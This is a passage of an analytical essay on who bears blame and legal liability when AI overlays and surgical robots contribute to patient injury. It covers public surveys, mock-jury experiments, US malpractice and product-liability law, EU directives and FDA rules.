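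The percentages show how many respondents chose each party, not how much blame they gave it. If every respondent thought the maker 40% responsible and the surgeon and hospital 30% each, the maker would score 100%. Of the 811 answers that named another party, 308 included a comment that nobody was responsible. Well over half of the 811 answers concerned the hip operation.

The respondents were more often male, medically trained and highly educated than the general public. This may not have affected the results much, since sex, age, education, occupation and past surgery together explained less than 3% of the variation in how often people blamed the surgeon or the maker.

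A smaller British survey shows how much wording can matter. Brar, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic surgery*, asked 216 people who was to blame for an accident after "a freak robotic malfunction (outside of the doctor's control)", and 61.8% chose the manufacturer. The question practically rules out blaming the doctor, though some people still did. Medical professionals chose the manufacturer more often than other respondents did, whereas healthcare workers in the international survey blamed surgeons slightly more. Perhaps the professionals took "outside of the doctor's control" more literally.

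### What patients expect of the surgeon

In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The interviewers first described the robots and some of their benefits, without using the term AI. Afterwards, 56% of the patients said they were quite or extremely willing to have an operation with a semi-autonomous robot. With so few patients, the true figure could plausibly be between 42% and 69%.

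Fewer than half of the patients were willing to let the robot control the instruments, and only 14% would let it make decisions that could leave them disabled. When they rated how much control they wanted the surgeon and the robot to have, nearly all wanted the surgeon to have more than equal control of every part of the operation, yet 38% wanted the robot to have more than equal control of the instruments. Some patients must therefore have wanted both to have more than equal control of the instruments, which is impossible at the same moment under any arbitration rule. They may have pictured a robot that does the cutting while the surgeon can overrule it, as under supervised autonomy.

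All the participants expected the surgeon to be physically present. They wanted her to oversee the robot's decisions and step in if something went wrong, but many feared that surgeons would come to depend on robots and lose the skill to take over. One patient asked whether a surgeon who had let the robot do everything up to that point would "actually know how to finish the surgery".

Wu and colleagues' interviews show what patients think they are agreeing to, but the paper doesn't report whom they would hold to account for an injury. Almost all the patients (98%) wanted to know beforehand how the robot would be used, and 74% wanted to know how the surgeon would deal with a system failure. A surgeon supervising a robot that can close a clip before she can react can't provide the protection patients expect, and a patient who learned this only after an injury could reasonably feel misled.

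People are less comfortable with remote surgery when the surgeon is farther away. In the British survey, 42.5% were comfortable with a surgeon operating from outside the room, 24.1% with one outside the hospital and 18.4% with one in another country. But 63.2% approved of British surgeons operating remotely on patients in developing countries, so many people seem to support an arrangement they wouldn't choose for themselves.

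Hospitals may attract more blame when they use AI. The University of Cambridge reports two studies, led by Jungmin Choi and Yeun Joon Kim, in which people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain or consider suing if AI was involved in an adverse event. The reaction was weaker when the physician seemed to work actively with the AI instead of just relying on it. These studies concern healthcare in general, but respondents in the surgical surveys similarly wanted the doctor to do more than watch.

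### What surgeons accept and what they want

Surgeons' professional bodies tend to accept that surgeons have final responsibility. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) write that in current practice "the surgeon clearly owns any decisions made while delivering care". They then ask whether a surgeon would be negligent for following flawed AI advice, or for ignoring advice that might have been better than her own judgment. The paper is a professional position, so it doesn't show how many surgeons agree.

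Other specialists are divided. *Radiologist burnout*, a review, cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a bad outcome from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four studies of colonoscopy staff, in which 132 of 275 respondents worried about a lack of accountability for misdiagnosis by AI. The combined figure is not very informative because the proportion ranged from 12% to 85% between studies.

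Surgeons' views are also mostly about tools they haven't used. Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, showed 53 surgeons from five continents footage of robotic operations on the upper digestive tract and asked about five kinds of AI assistance. The average usefulness scores, apparently out of 5, were:

| AI function | Usefulness |
|---|---|
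| Recognising anatomy | 4.57 |
| Detecting risks | 4.45 |
| Answering through a model that combines images and language | 3.94 |
| Guiding decisions | 3.51 |
| Recognising the current step of the operation | 3.36 |

Although 79.2% had never used such tools during surgery, 75.5% (40 surgeons) felt confident about relying on clinically validated ones. At most 11 of those 40 had used one during surgery, so at least 29 were confident without having done so. They may have been thinking mainly of the word "validated", but confidence before first use is still a poor sign for anyone counting on surgeons to be suspicious of the tools.

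The surgeons rated help with anatomy well above help with decisions, perhaps because they want information but also want to make the decisions themselves. Information and decisions aren't always separate, as in the hidden duct case.

### A dose of chemotherapy

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on blame for following AI, though it did not involve a robot. The 2,000 participants, a representative sample of US adults, each read about a doctor choosing a drug dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

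Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added Germany because courts there rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves, where US courts use juries. The average ratings, with higher numbers meaning less blame, were:

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, repeat | German public | German physicians |
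|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice. Isolating the AI's effect therefore requires comparing doctors who gave the same dose. In 2020, giving the standard dose was rated 5.77 when the AI supported it and 4.55 when the AI advised against it. Giving the unusual dose was rated 5.09 and 3.87, respectively. The AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points for both doses, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68.

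The overall pattern held in the US repeat, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the advantage of agreeing with the AI was only 0.42 points, about a third of what it had been. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in some other way. Among German laypeople, the advantage was 0.30 points for the standard dose and only 0.07 for the unusual one.

The German physicians were more lenient overall and rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one. The analysis included only 248 of them, all from four university hospitals, so court experts might judge differently. Still, the result doesn't suggest that professionals would be much harsher than laypeople on a doctor who followed unusual advice from a machine.

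### A bleed that the software saw

The comparison is simpler when the doctor's mistake stays the same and only the software's answer changes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes such an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They decided whether a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or a cancer in the chest had met his duty of care.

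Some participants also learned how often the software was wrong. One figure was a false omission rate of 1%, meaning that one in a hundred scans it passed as clear contained an abnormality. The other was a false discovery rate of 50%, meaning that half of its alarms were false. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

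| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% false omissions | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI software found the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient over the radiologist was 16.6 percentage points higher than when there was no software. When the software missed the bleed too, the difference from having no software was small enough to be chance. The software's miss clearly helped the radiologist's defence only when participants knew how rarely it missed anything.

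It may be fair to blame the radiologist more in the first situation, because the alarm prompted him to look again and a juror may reasonably expect a good explanation for ignoring it. However, that depends on how often the alarm is false. Learning that half of all alarms were false removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case but made much less difference in the cancer case.

### Why deference can be the safer choice

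Suppose a surgeon and an overlay disagree about which tube is the cystic duct, and one of them is right. Clipping the wrong tube would injure the patient equally badly whichever of them was wrong. Going by the brain-bleed figures, which are a rough guide here, jurors would side with the patient 72.9% of the time if the surgeon overruled software that was right, and 50% of the time if she and the software were both wrong.

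If she is 55% sure that the software is wrong, she should overrule it for the patient's sake, because that lowers the chance of injury from 55% to 45%. But her chance of causing an injury and then losing the case is about 33% if she overrules it (45% × 72.9%) and 27.5% if she follows it (55% × 50%), so she is legally safer following advice she thinks is probably wrong. Overruling the software becomes safer for her as well as the patient only when she is more than about 59% sure that it is wrong.

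The gap between 50% and 59% covers the uncertain cases in which a second opinion is most useful. A surgeon who defers to the software in those cases provides less of the independent judgment the hospital put her there for. Courts see only the cases in which overruling the software went wrong, because when she overrules it and is right, there is no injury to bring to trial.

Publishing error rates doesn't necessarily solve this. With the rates from the experiment, the two percentages fall to 48.8% and 34%, so the surgeon is less likely to lose either way. But the point at which overruling becomes safer for her is still about 59%, because the error rates reduce blame for following and for overruling by nearly the same proportion. In the cancer case, that point is 55% without the error rates and 56% with them.

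Changing the order of work seems more promising. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by members of the same group, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About 75% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) when the radiologist read it alone first and then again with the AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after a single reading, though by these counts the increase is 41%.

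If participants judged shared mistakes as before, this would lower the surgeon's threshold from 59% to about 51%, almost removing the conflict with the patient's interest. Nobody has tested that assumption. It also isn't known whether reading twice reduces liability when the AI misses an abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

Surgeons could do something similar by marking the duct before the overlay appears, but this would record every change of mind. Jurors might judge a surgeon more harshly if she marked the right duct, saw the overlay and then clipped the wrong one than if she had made no mark at all. That risk would give her a reason to stick to her first answer even when the overlay was right.

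Records can also strengthen the incentive to defer to AI. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store AI findings with the scans, so a lawyer can later find an alarm that a radiologist dismissed. The detailed recordings that investigators need after a robotic operation would also preserve ignored warnings, so it would be important to include the surgeon's reasons and the software's false alarms too.

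These experiments measure how people judge doctors, not whether doctors defer to AI to avoid lawsuits. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) mentions other research in which AI led physicians to change treatment decisions, but those physicians may simply have found the advice persuasive.

### From a questionnaire to a verdict

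In the chemotherapy experiment, participants read a few paragraphs and answered alone. Jurors in a real case would hear experts for both sides and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. Tacconelli and colleagues also told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the patient's decline, whereas the cause of the strokes in the TruDi cases is disputed.

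Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished their survey because they failed questions about what they had just read. Jurors in a long trial about software may be just as confused, but including these people didn't change the findings.

The effect of AI on real juries could be smaller or larger than in the questionnaires. If twelve people answered independently at the rates in the brain-bleed experiment, a majority would side with the patient about 56% of the time without AI, and about 92% of the time when the AI had found the bleed. Discussion might then strengthen that majority or, with good expert evidence, overturn it.

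Whom people blame also depends on which parties they can choose from. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment about generative AI, 199 US participants divided fault among the victim, the organisation that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About a third assigned some fault to the AI. Participants then learned that the AI was not a legal person and couldn't bear fault, and had to divide the fault again. The AI's share often moved to the victim and the user.

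In an operating room, the user would be the surgeon. Jamjoom and colleagues let respondents blame the robot's maker but not the robot itself, so anyone who blamed the machine had to choose somebody else. Most presumably chose the maker, but some may have chosen the surgeon, especially when she had recommended the robot or was standing next to it.

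## Law and professional rules on who pays and who decides

At trial, a judge tells the jurors what the patient has to prove, which differs for the surgeon, the maker and the hospital. In a hypothetical US case, an AI overlay colours the main bile duct as if it were the cystic duct during a robotic gallbladder removal. The surgeon uses the robot to clip and cut the duct. The patient needs a major repair and sues all three.

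### The claim against the surgeon

To win a malpractice claim, a patient must show that the surgeon fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done in the circumstances, so a cut duct doesn't prove a breach by itself. Hashimoto and colleagues, in their white paper for the surgical society SAGES, apply the same test to surgeons who use AI. A surgeon who follows a flawed AI recommendation can be negligent if a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised it as wrong.

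Much therefore depends on what the surgeon could see. If she clipped the duct without the critical view of safety, the patient's expert can testify that a competent surgeon would have waited for that view, whatever the overlay showed. If inflammation made the view impossible, the expert would have to argue that she should have taken an X-ray of the ducts or stopped. In either case, the overlay is one of the circumstances, but it doesn't replace the ordinary precautions.

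Her lawyer might point to the experiment in which surgeons accepted most of the wrong overlays. That would show the mistake is common, but a court can still find a common mistake careless. The surgeons in the experiment also had only still frames, while she could have dissected further before clipping.

Hashimoto and colleagues write that courts have seldom excused doctors who blamed a tool, and have held them liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, because judges expect doctors to verify critical information themselves. They cite a 2021 review article but no cases, and they acknowledge that formal precedent on surgical AI is scarce. I would treat the claim as a reasonable forecast. The reasoning applies well to a surgeon who can see the duct clearly and check the overlay against the anatomy, but poorly to the fast clip case, where she has no time to verify anything.

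The patient could also claim that she never properly consented. Hashimoto and colleagues think surgeons should explain what the AI does, how they can override it and what training they have had with it. But a patient who wasn't told about the overlay would usually also have to show that knowing about it would have changed the decision to have the operation. Almost all the patients interviewed at Vanderbilt wanted to know how the robot would be used, but that doesn't mean they would have refused surgery if they had been told.

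### The claim against the maker

Law360's *AI in the Operating Room* (2024), written by lawyers for device makers, describes two main claims a patient could bring over the product. To prove a design defect, one of the two, she must show that the design made the device unreasonably dangerous and that this caused her injury. She usually also needs to describe an alternative design that would have avoided the danger. She might argue that the software should have left the duct uncoloured and displayed a clear notice whenever its confidence was low.

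A single wrong overlay is weak evidence that the design was at fault, because every system of this kind makes some errors. To prove fault, the patient would need to know how the software performed on similar images, and the maker holds most of those data. The patients in the TruDi suits face the same difficulty.

The other claim is failure to warn. Suppose the maker's tests found errors in 1% of ordinary operations and 15% of those on badly inflamed gallbladders, but the manual gives only the overall rate of 2%. A surgeon who reads the manual before operating on a badly inflamed gallbladder would expect a 2% risk of error instead of 15%. The patient would still have to show that a proper warning would have changed what happened, so the claim could fail if the surgeon testifies that she never opened the manual.

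Law360 advises makers to acknowledge that all AI makes errors, put clauses denying liability in their contracts, and show how confident the software is in each recommendation. Only the confidence ratings could help a surgeon avoid the wrong duct, and only if they are accurate. A general warning that AI can be wrong gives her nothing to act on, though it may later help the maker's legal defense. Hashimoto and colleagues also note that makers may use contracts to pass the cost of claims to hospitals. The maker may then have less reason to fix a fault that only it can fix.

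Replacing a person with software can change the kind of claim a patient brings. If a company representative in the operating room points to the wrong duct, the patient can sue over the representative's negligence. If a software overlay marks the wrong duct instead, she has to bring a claim under product law and identify a defect in the software or its warnings.

### Warning the hospital as well as the surgeon

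In most US states, the maker of a medical product can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, known in law as a "learned intermediary". A case about a da Vinci surgical robot tested whether warning the doctor also meets any duty to warn the hospital.

In September 2008, the urologist Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a surgical robot at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. Bildsten had performed between 80 and 100 open prostate removals but only two robotic ones, both under supervision. Taylor's was his first unsupervised robotic operation. Intuitive, the robot's maker, advised surgeons to begin with simple cases, to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had had three lower abdominal operations, and Bildsten didn't use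 the steep tilt because of Taylor's weight.

Taylor's rectum tore during the operation. Afterwards he was incontinent, wore a colostomy bag and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

The doctors and the hospital settled before trial. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten, but in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017) the Washington Supreme Court set that verdict aside. The trial judge should have told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot. According to the court, a surgeon's role is to pass the maker's warnings on to patients, not to the hospital. The hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot, and it can't set sensible requirements without knowing the risks. The court compared the hospital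 to an airline, which needs the aircraft manual as much as its pilots do.

Harrison let surgeons operate alone after two supervised procedures, the number Intuitive's training required. Two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts at the trial said surgeons gain confidence with the robot only after 150 to 250 procedures.

The court also ruled that strict liability applies to the warnings, so Intuitive could be liable if a jury found them inadequate, even if the company had taken reasonable care. But the court did not find Intuitive liable. It ordered a new trial and accepted that a jury could consider whether Bildsten's own negligence was a "superseding cause", which would free the company from liability.

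Taylor's robot copied the surgeon's movements and gave no AI advice, but the same reasoning applies well to an overlay. A hospital that knew about the 15% error rate could forbid the overlay for inflamed gallbladders or require an X-ray before clipping. A committee can make such rules weeks before an operation, while the surgeon may not discover the problem until the clip applier is already around the duct. But a hospital can also ignore a warning, as Bildsten did when he operated despite knowing that Taylor "was not an optimal candidate".

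The decision rests on a Washington statute, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it an outlier that other states are unlikely to adopt, though the firm is hardly neutral, since it describes this as fortunate. A hospital in another state may not have the same right to a warning.

### The claim against the hospital

A hospital can be liable for its own carelessness as well as its employees'. Washington's courts call the hospital's own carelessness corporate negligence. They expect a hospital to ensure that its medical staff are competent, partly because it is well placed to monitor them.

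Hashimoto and colleagues list several ways a hospital could fall short in its use of AI. It might buy a system that nobody had properly tested, use it on patients it was unsuitable for, neglect updates, or keep using it after its performance had declined. The patient in the bile duct case would have to show one of these failures and connect it to her injury. If the hospital had recorded six wrong overlays in inflamed gallbladders in the previous three months and told nobody, her claim would be strong. If it had never recorded any, she could argue that it should have been monitoring the software, but would find it harder to prove that monitoring would have revealed the problem in time.

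A jury that holds all three parties responsible has to divide the fault. Suppose the damages are $1 million and the jury assigns 50% to the surgeon, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the maker. In some states, each pays only its own share, so if one can't pay, the patient loses that party's share. In other states, she may be able to collect the full amount from one party, which then has to recover the rest from the other two.

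These percentages differ from the shares in the ResQu model. A surgeon who follows the overlay 99% of the time has little causal responsibility by the model's measure, but a jury could still assign her half of the fault for skipping a check that competent surgeons perform.

### New rules on defective software in Europe

If the operation took place in the EU, the patient could have an easier case against the maker under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers products that first go on the market or into service on or after 9 December 2026. A robot that a hospital started using a month earlier stays under the old rules, even if it injures someone in 2029, unless perhaps someone substantially modifies it in the meantime.

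The new directive counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. The patient has to prove that the software lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and that this injured her, without having to prove that the developer was careless.

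In deciding whether software is defective, a court must consider how people can be expected to use it, whether it keeps learning after sale, and any recall. If the software is meant to prevent harm, the court must also consider any failure to do so. A patient could cite the experiments on automation bias to argue that surgeons can be expected to follow a wrong overlay that is presented as certain. It would then be harder for the maker to argue that the surgeon should have ignored the overlay.

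A maker also remains responsible for defects caused by updates within its control, or by a lack of updates needed for safety. It can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. That defence would be weak if the maker's own tests had shown a 15% error rate in inflamed tissue.

Once the patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose the evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is useful when the evidence is a large file of software logs. These rules would not necessarily have helped Erin Ralph, who wanted to question Acclarent before she sued, because the directive leaves disclosure before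 a lawsuit to national law.

The directive also lets courts presume some of what the patient would otherwise have to prove:

| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the injury | The product was defective |
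| The product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The maker can rebut all of these presumptions. In the bile duct case, if the overlay marked the wrong tube in a clear picture, that might count as an obvious malfunction. The error would be less obvious in inflamed tissue, and the patient would probably have to rely on the presumption in the last row. She would have to show that the technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and that a defect was likely. An expert who reran the software on similar recordings might be able to show that.

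The maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the surgeon was also at fault. If the damages are €1 million and the surgeon was 60% to blame, the maker of a defective overlay still owes the patient the full €1 million. A contract with the hospital can't take away the patient's right to that amount. Makers therefore gain less from treating the surgeon as a moral crumple zone. But national law may let the maker recover part of the money from the surgeon or hospital afterwards, and they would then argue about the surgeon's mistake in a second dispute.

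The directive also makes it less likely that a patient will be left without a company to claim against. Acclarent says it only distributed TruDi, but under the directive a company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on a product counts as one. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer can be liable as well. If nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, the patient can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable itself.

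### The missing rules for claims based on fault

The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover ordinary negligence claims against the surgeon or hospital. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims that a person's fault led to harm by AI. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving these questions to each country's law.

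The patient may find it easier to obtain the maker's test results than the hospital's record of wrong overlays, depending on where she sues. Lawyers could therefore choose to sue the maker even when the hospital was better able to prevent the injury. A hospital that develops an overlay for its own use may count as a manufacturer, so it could face less liability if it bought the software instead.

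### A duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act regulates the design, sale and use of AI systems. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot faults, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

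Most medical devices that contain AI count as high-risk, according to the law firm DLA Piper, and their makers must meet these requirements as well as the rules for medical devices. Another firm, Taylor Wessing, reports that negotiators confirmed this in May 2026, when they agreed on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the package came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. A grace period also covers systems already on the market, so some overlays that surgeons use in late 2028 may not have to comply.

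The delay also affects compensation. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect, as in the second row of the table, but until August 2028 a patient can't base that presumption on Article 14. She would have to rely on existing rules, such as those for medical devices.

Article 14 places a duty on the maker, which is well placed to prevent some errors, for instance by making the robot slow down near the bile duct. A stop button alone shouldn't count as effective oversight when the robot places a clip too fast for the surgeon to stop it.

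The part about automation bias seems less useful, because greater wariness doesn't help surgeons tell which overlays are wrong. A maker could mention the bias in a training slide and leave the display unchanged. A stricter reading would require the maker to test whether surgeons catch planted errors, as Morais and colleagues did, and to change the display if the surgeons miss them.

The AI Act also requires hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* shows that the delay also covers this part of the act. Arguably, the list should include time and independent evidence, which even a competent, trained surgeon lacks in the fast clip and hidden duct cases.

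### Advice and movement under FDA rules

In the US, the FDA decides which devices companies may sell, but clearance doesn't determine who pays for an injury. US law exempts some software that only gives advice from clearance if doctors can review the basis of each recommendation themselves, but it doesn't exempt software that analyses medical images. A duct overlay analyses the endoscope picture, so it counts as a device, as Medtronic's Instrument Exit Point does.

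Hashimoto and colleagues describe a framework the FDA proposed in 2019 for judging the risk of medical software that learns. Under the framework, risk depends on how much the software's information matters to the decision, from informing treatment to determining it, and on how serious the patient's condition is. An overlay that shows a surgeon where to cut would presumably rank high on both.

Regulators normally review software that moves an instrument as part of the robot or tool it controls. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* reports that most surgical robots the FDA has allowed on the market are in class II, for moderate risk. Many enter through the 510(k) route, in which the maker cites an earlier device as a precedent. An overlay can take the same route, so it may face a similar review, although a wrong movement gives the surgeon less chance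 to intervene than a wrong overlay does.

The article also warns of "predicate creep", in which makers keep adding features to a device while claiming it is still equivalent to an older one. A robot that steadies the surgeon's hand might lead to one that nudges it toward a target, and later to one that places a clip. Each step could look small, even though the surgeon only watches the last robot work. Software that changes after clearance poses a related problem. The FDA lets makers submit a plan in advance that describes the changes and how they will test them, and changes within the plan don't need a new submission.

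The article suggests moving robots with more autonomy to class III, the high-risk category. That could bring stricter testing before sale but leave injured patients with fewer legal claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval, which class III devices usually need, blocks most state-law claims that a device's design or warnings were inadequate. A patient injured by such a robot might then have to seek compensation mainly from the surgeon and the hospital, even if only the maker could have prevented the error.

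### Standard terms for handing over responsibility

*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) proposes settling these questions before the operation with "Robo-terms", which would define what the robot's maker, the hospital and the surgeon must do at each stage of robotic surgery. Robo-terms are modelled on Incoterms, the standard terms that international traders use to divide costs and risks. Under one Incoterm, for example, the seller bears the risk of damage until the goods are on board the ship, and the buyer bears it from then on.

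The advantage is that the parties would agree before any of them had to explain an injury. A hospital could require the maker to take responsibility for the overlay's published error rate, and the maker could require the hospital to install updates within a week. Japan's telesurgery guidelines already call for a written agreement between hospitals.

But goods are loaded only once, while under shared control the relative weight of the surgeon's and the machine's commands can change several times a second. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues themselves describe a case that standard terms would not easily cover. A robot stalls without hurting the patient, the surgeon takes over by hand, and the patient is injured. The cause could be the stall, the delay in taking over or the surgeon's inexperience. A term that made the surgeon responsible from the moment of takeover would be clear, but it would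 blame her for a situation that began before she took over.

The terms would also depend on every party accepting them. A company that sells the only suitable robot could insist that the hospital take most of the risk, and a surgeon employed by the hospital may have little say. Robo-terms would give duties to those able to prevent errors only if the parties negotiated that. One remedy would be a rule that nobody can take on a duty without the information, time and authority to carry it out. The patient isn't a party to the agreement, so it shouldn't limit her claims.

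Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues also want a standard system for reporting near misses as well as injuries. The reports would show which party had been catching each kind of error, which would help in drafting the terms.

### Certificates and hospital oversight

SAGES's proposals start with the hospital, where Hashimoto and colleagues recommend a committee to review AI systems, regular audits of their performance, and a chief health AI officer who can withdraw systems that perform poorly. They also suggest having specialists check clinicians' daily use of AI, much as clinical pharmacists check how doctors use drugs. In the bile duct case, such a specialist might have reviewed a sample of overlays each week and noticed that errors were more common when the gallbladder was inflamed.

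These duties go to people who can prevent the next injury without having to catch an error during an operation. The main difficulty is cost. Hashimoto and colleagues expect many hospitals to lack the money and expertise, and suggest sharing the work with specialty societies and insurers. They also acknowledge that the measures may not settle who is liable when a patient is harmed.

Their proposal to certify surgeons for specific AI tools is less convincing. They argue that knowing how a system tends to fail matters more for a surgeon than repeated practice with it, and that a certificate would give hospitals and surgeons a clear standard. But Bildsten had met his hospital's requirements when he operated on Taylor, and physicians trained in AI literacy still did worse when given flawed advice. A certificate would be more reassuring if surgeons had to earn it by catching wrong overlays, for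 example in 20 recorded operations where examiners had planted four errors.

Certification could also have odd legal effects that don't depend on who could have prevented an injury. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that a surgeon who didn't tell the patient she had no certificate could be in breach of informed consent, even if she operated properly. A certified surgeon who clipped the wrong duct could cite her certificate as evidence of competence.

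They would also require developers to build in limits that make their products hard for surgeons to use on unsuitable patients. Developers should have this duty because they know which patients they tested the software on.

*Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) is a surgeon's opinion piece in a publication of the American College of Surgeons. Jacobs wants the profession to develop national standards before a serious accident forces it to. He compares them to the standards that the College and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, created in the last century. He asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer should be accountable, but doesn't choose between them.

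### Keeping the surgeon in charge

*Evolving surgical teams* proposes that surgeons remain the primary decision-makers. The AI would offer several options for the next step, each with an estimated chance of a good result and a range of uncertainty. The surgeon would choose one, change it if necessary and carry it out. The rest of the team would receive instructions suited to their roles. The article presents this as a way to clarify liability and preserve the chain of command.

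Having the surgeon choose from the software's options would make it clearer who chose the step, and a record of the options and her choice would help an investigator. But in the hidden duct case, all the options would come from software using the same obscured picture, so the surgeon would be responsible for a choice she had no independent means of making. The article cites evidence that people and AI working together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, and that such teams do worst at making decisions. This gives reason to doubt that a surgeon's final choice will reliably correct the software.

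The plan to give each team member different information also has a drawback. Limiting operational information to the main decision-makers may prevent confusion, but an assistant who doesn't know which tube the surgeon has chosen can't object to the choice. The same article warns that surgeons who see themselves as the sole decision-maker can cause catastrophes by failing to address their colleagues' concerns.

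The surgeon could keep the final decision while someone else had a real chance to catch her mistake. For instance, before she clipped the duct, an assistant watching the picture without the overlay would have to identify the tube independently, and the team would have to pause if the two disagreed. The hospital would be responsible for providing the second screen and for backing an assistant who called for a pause.
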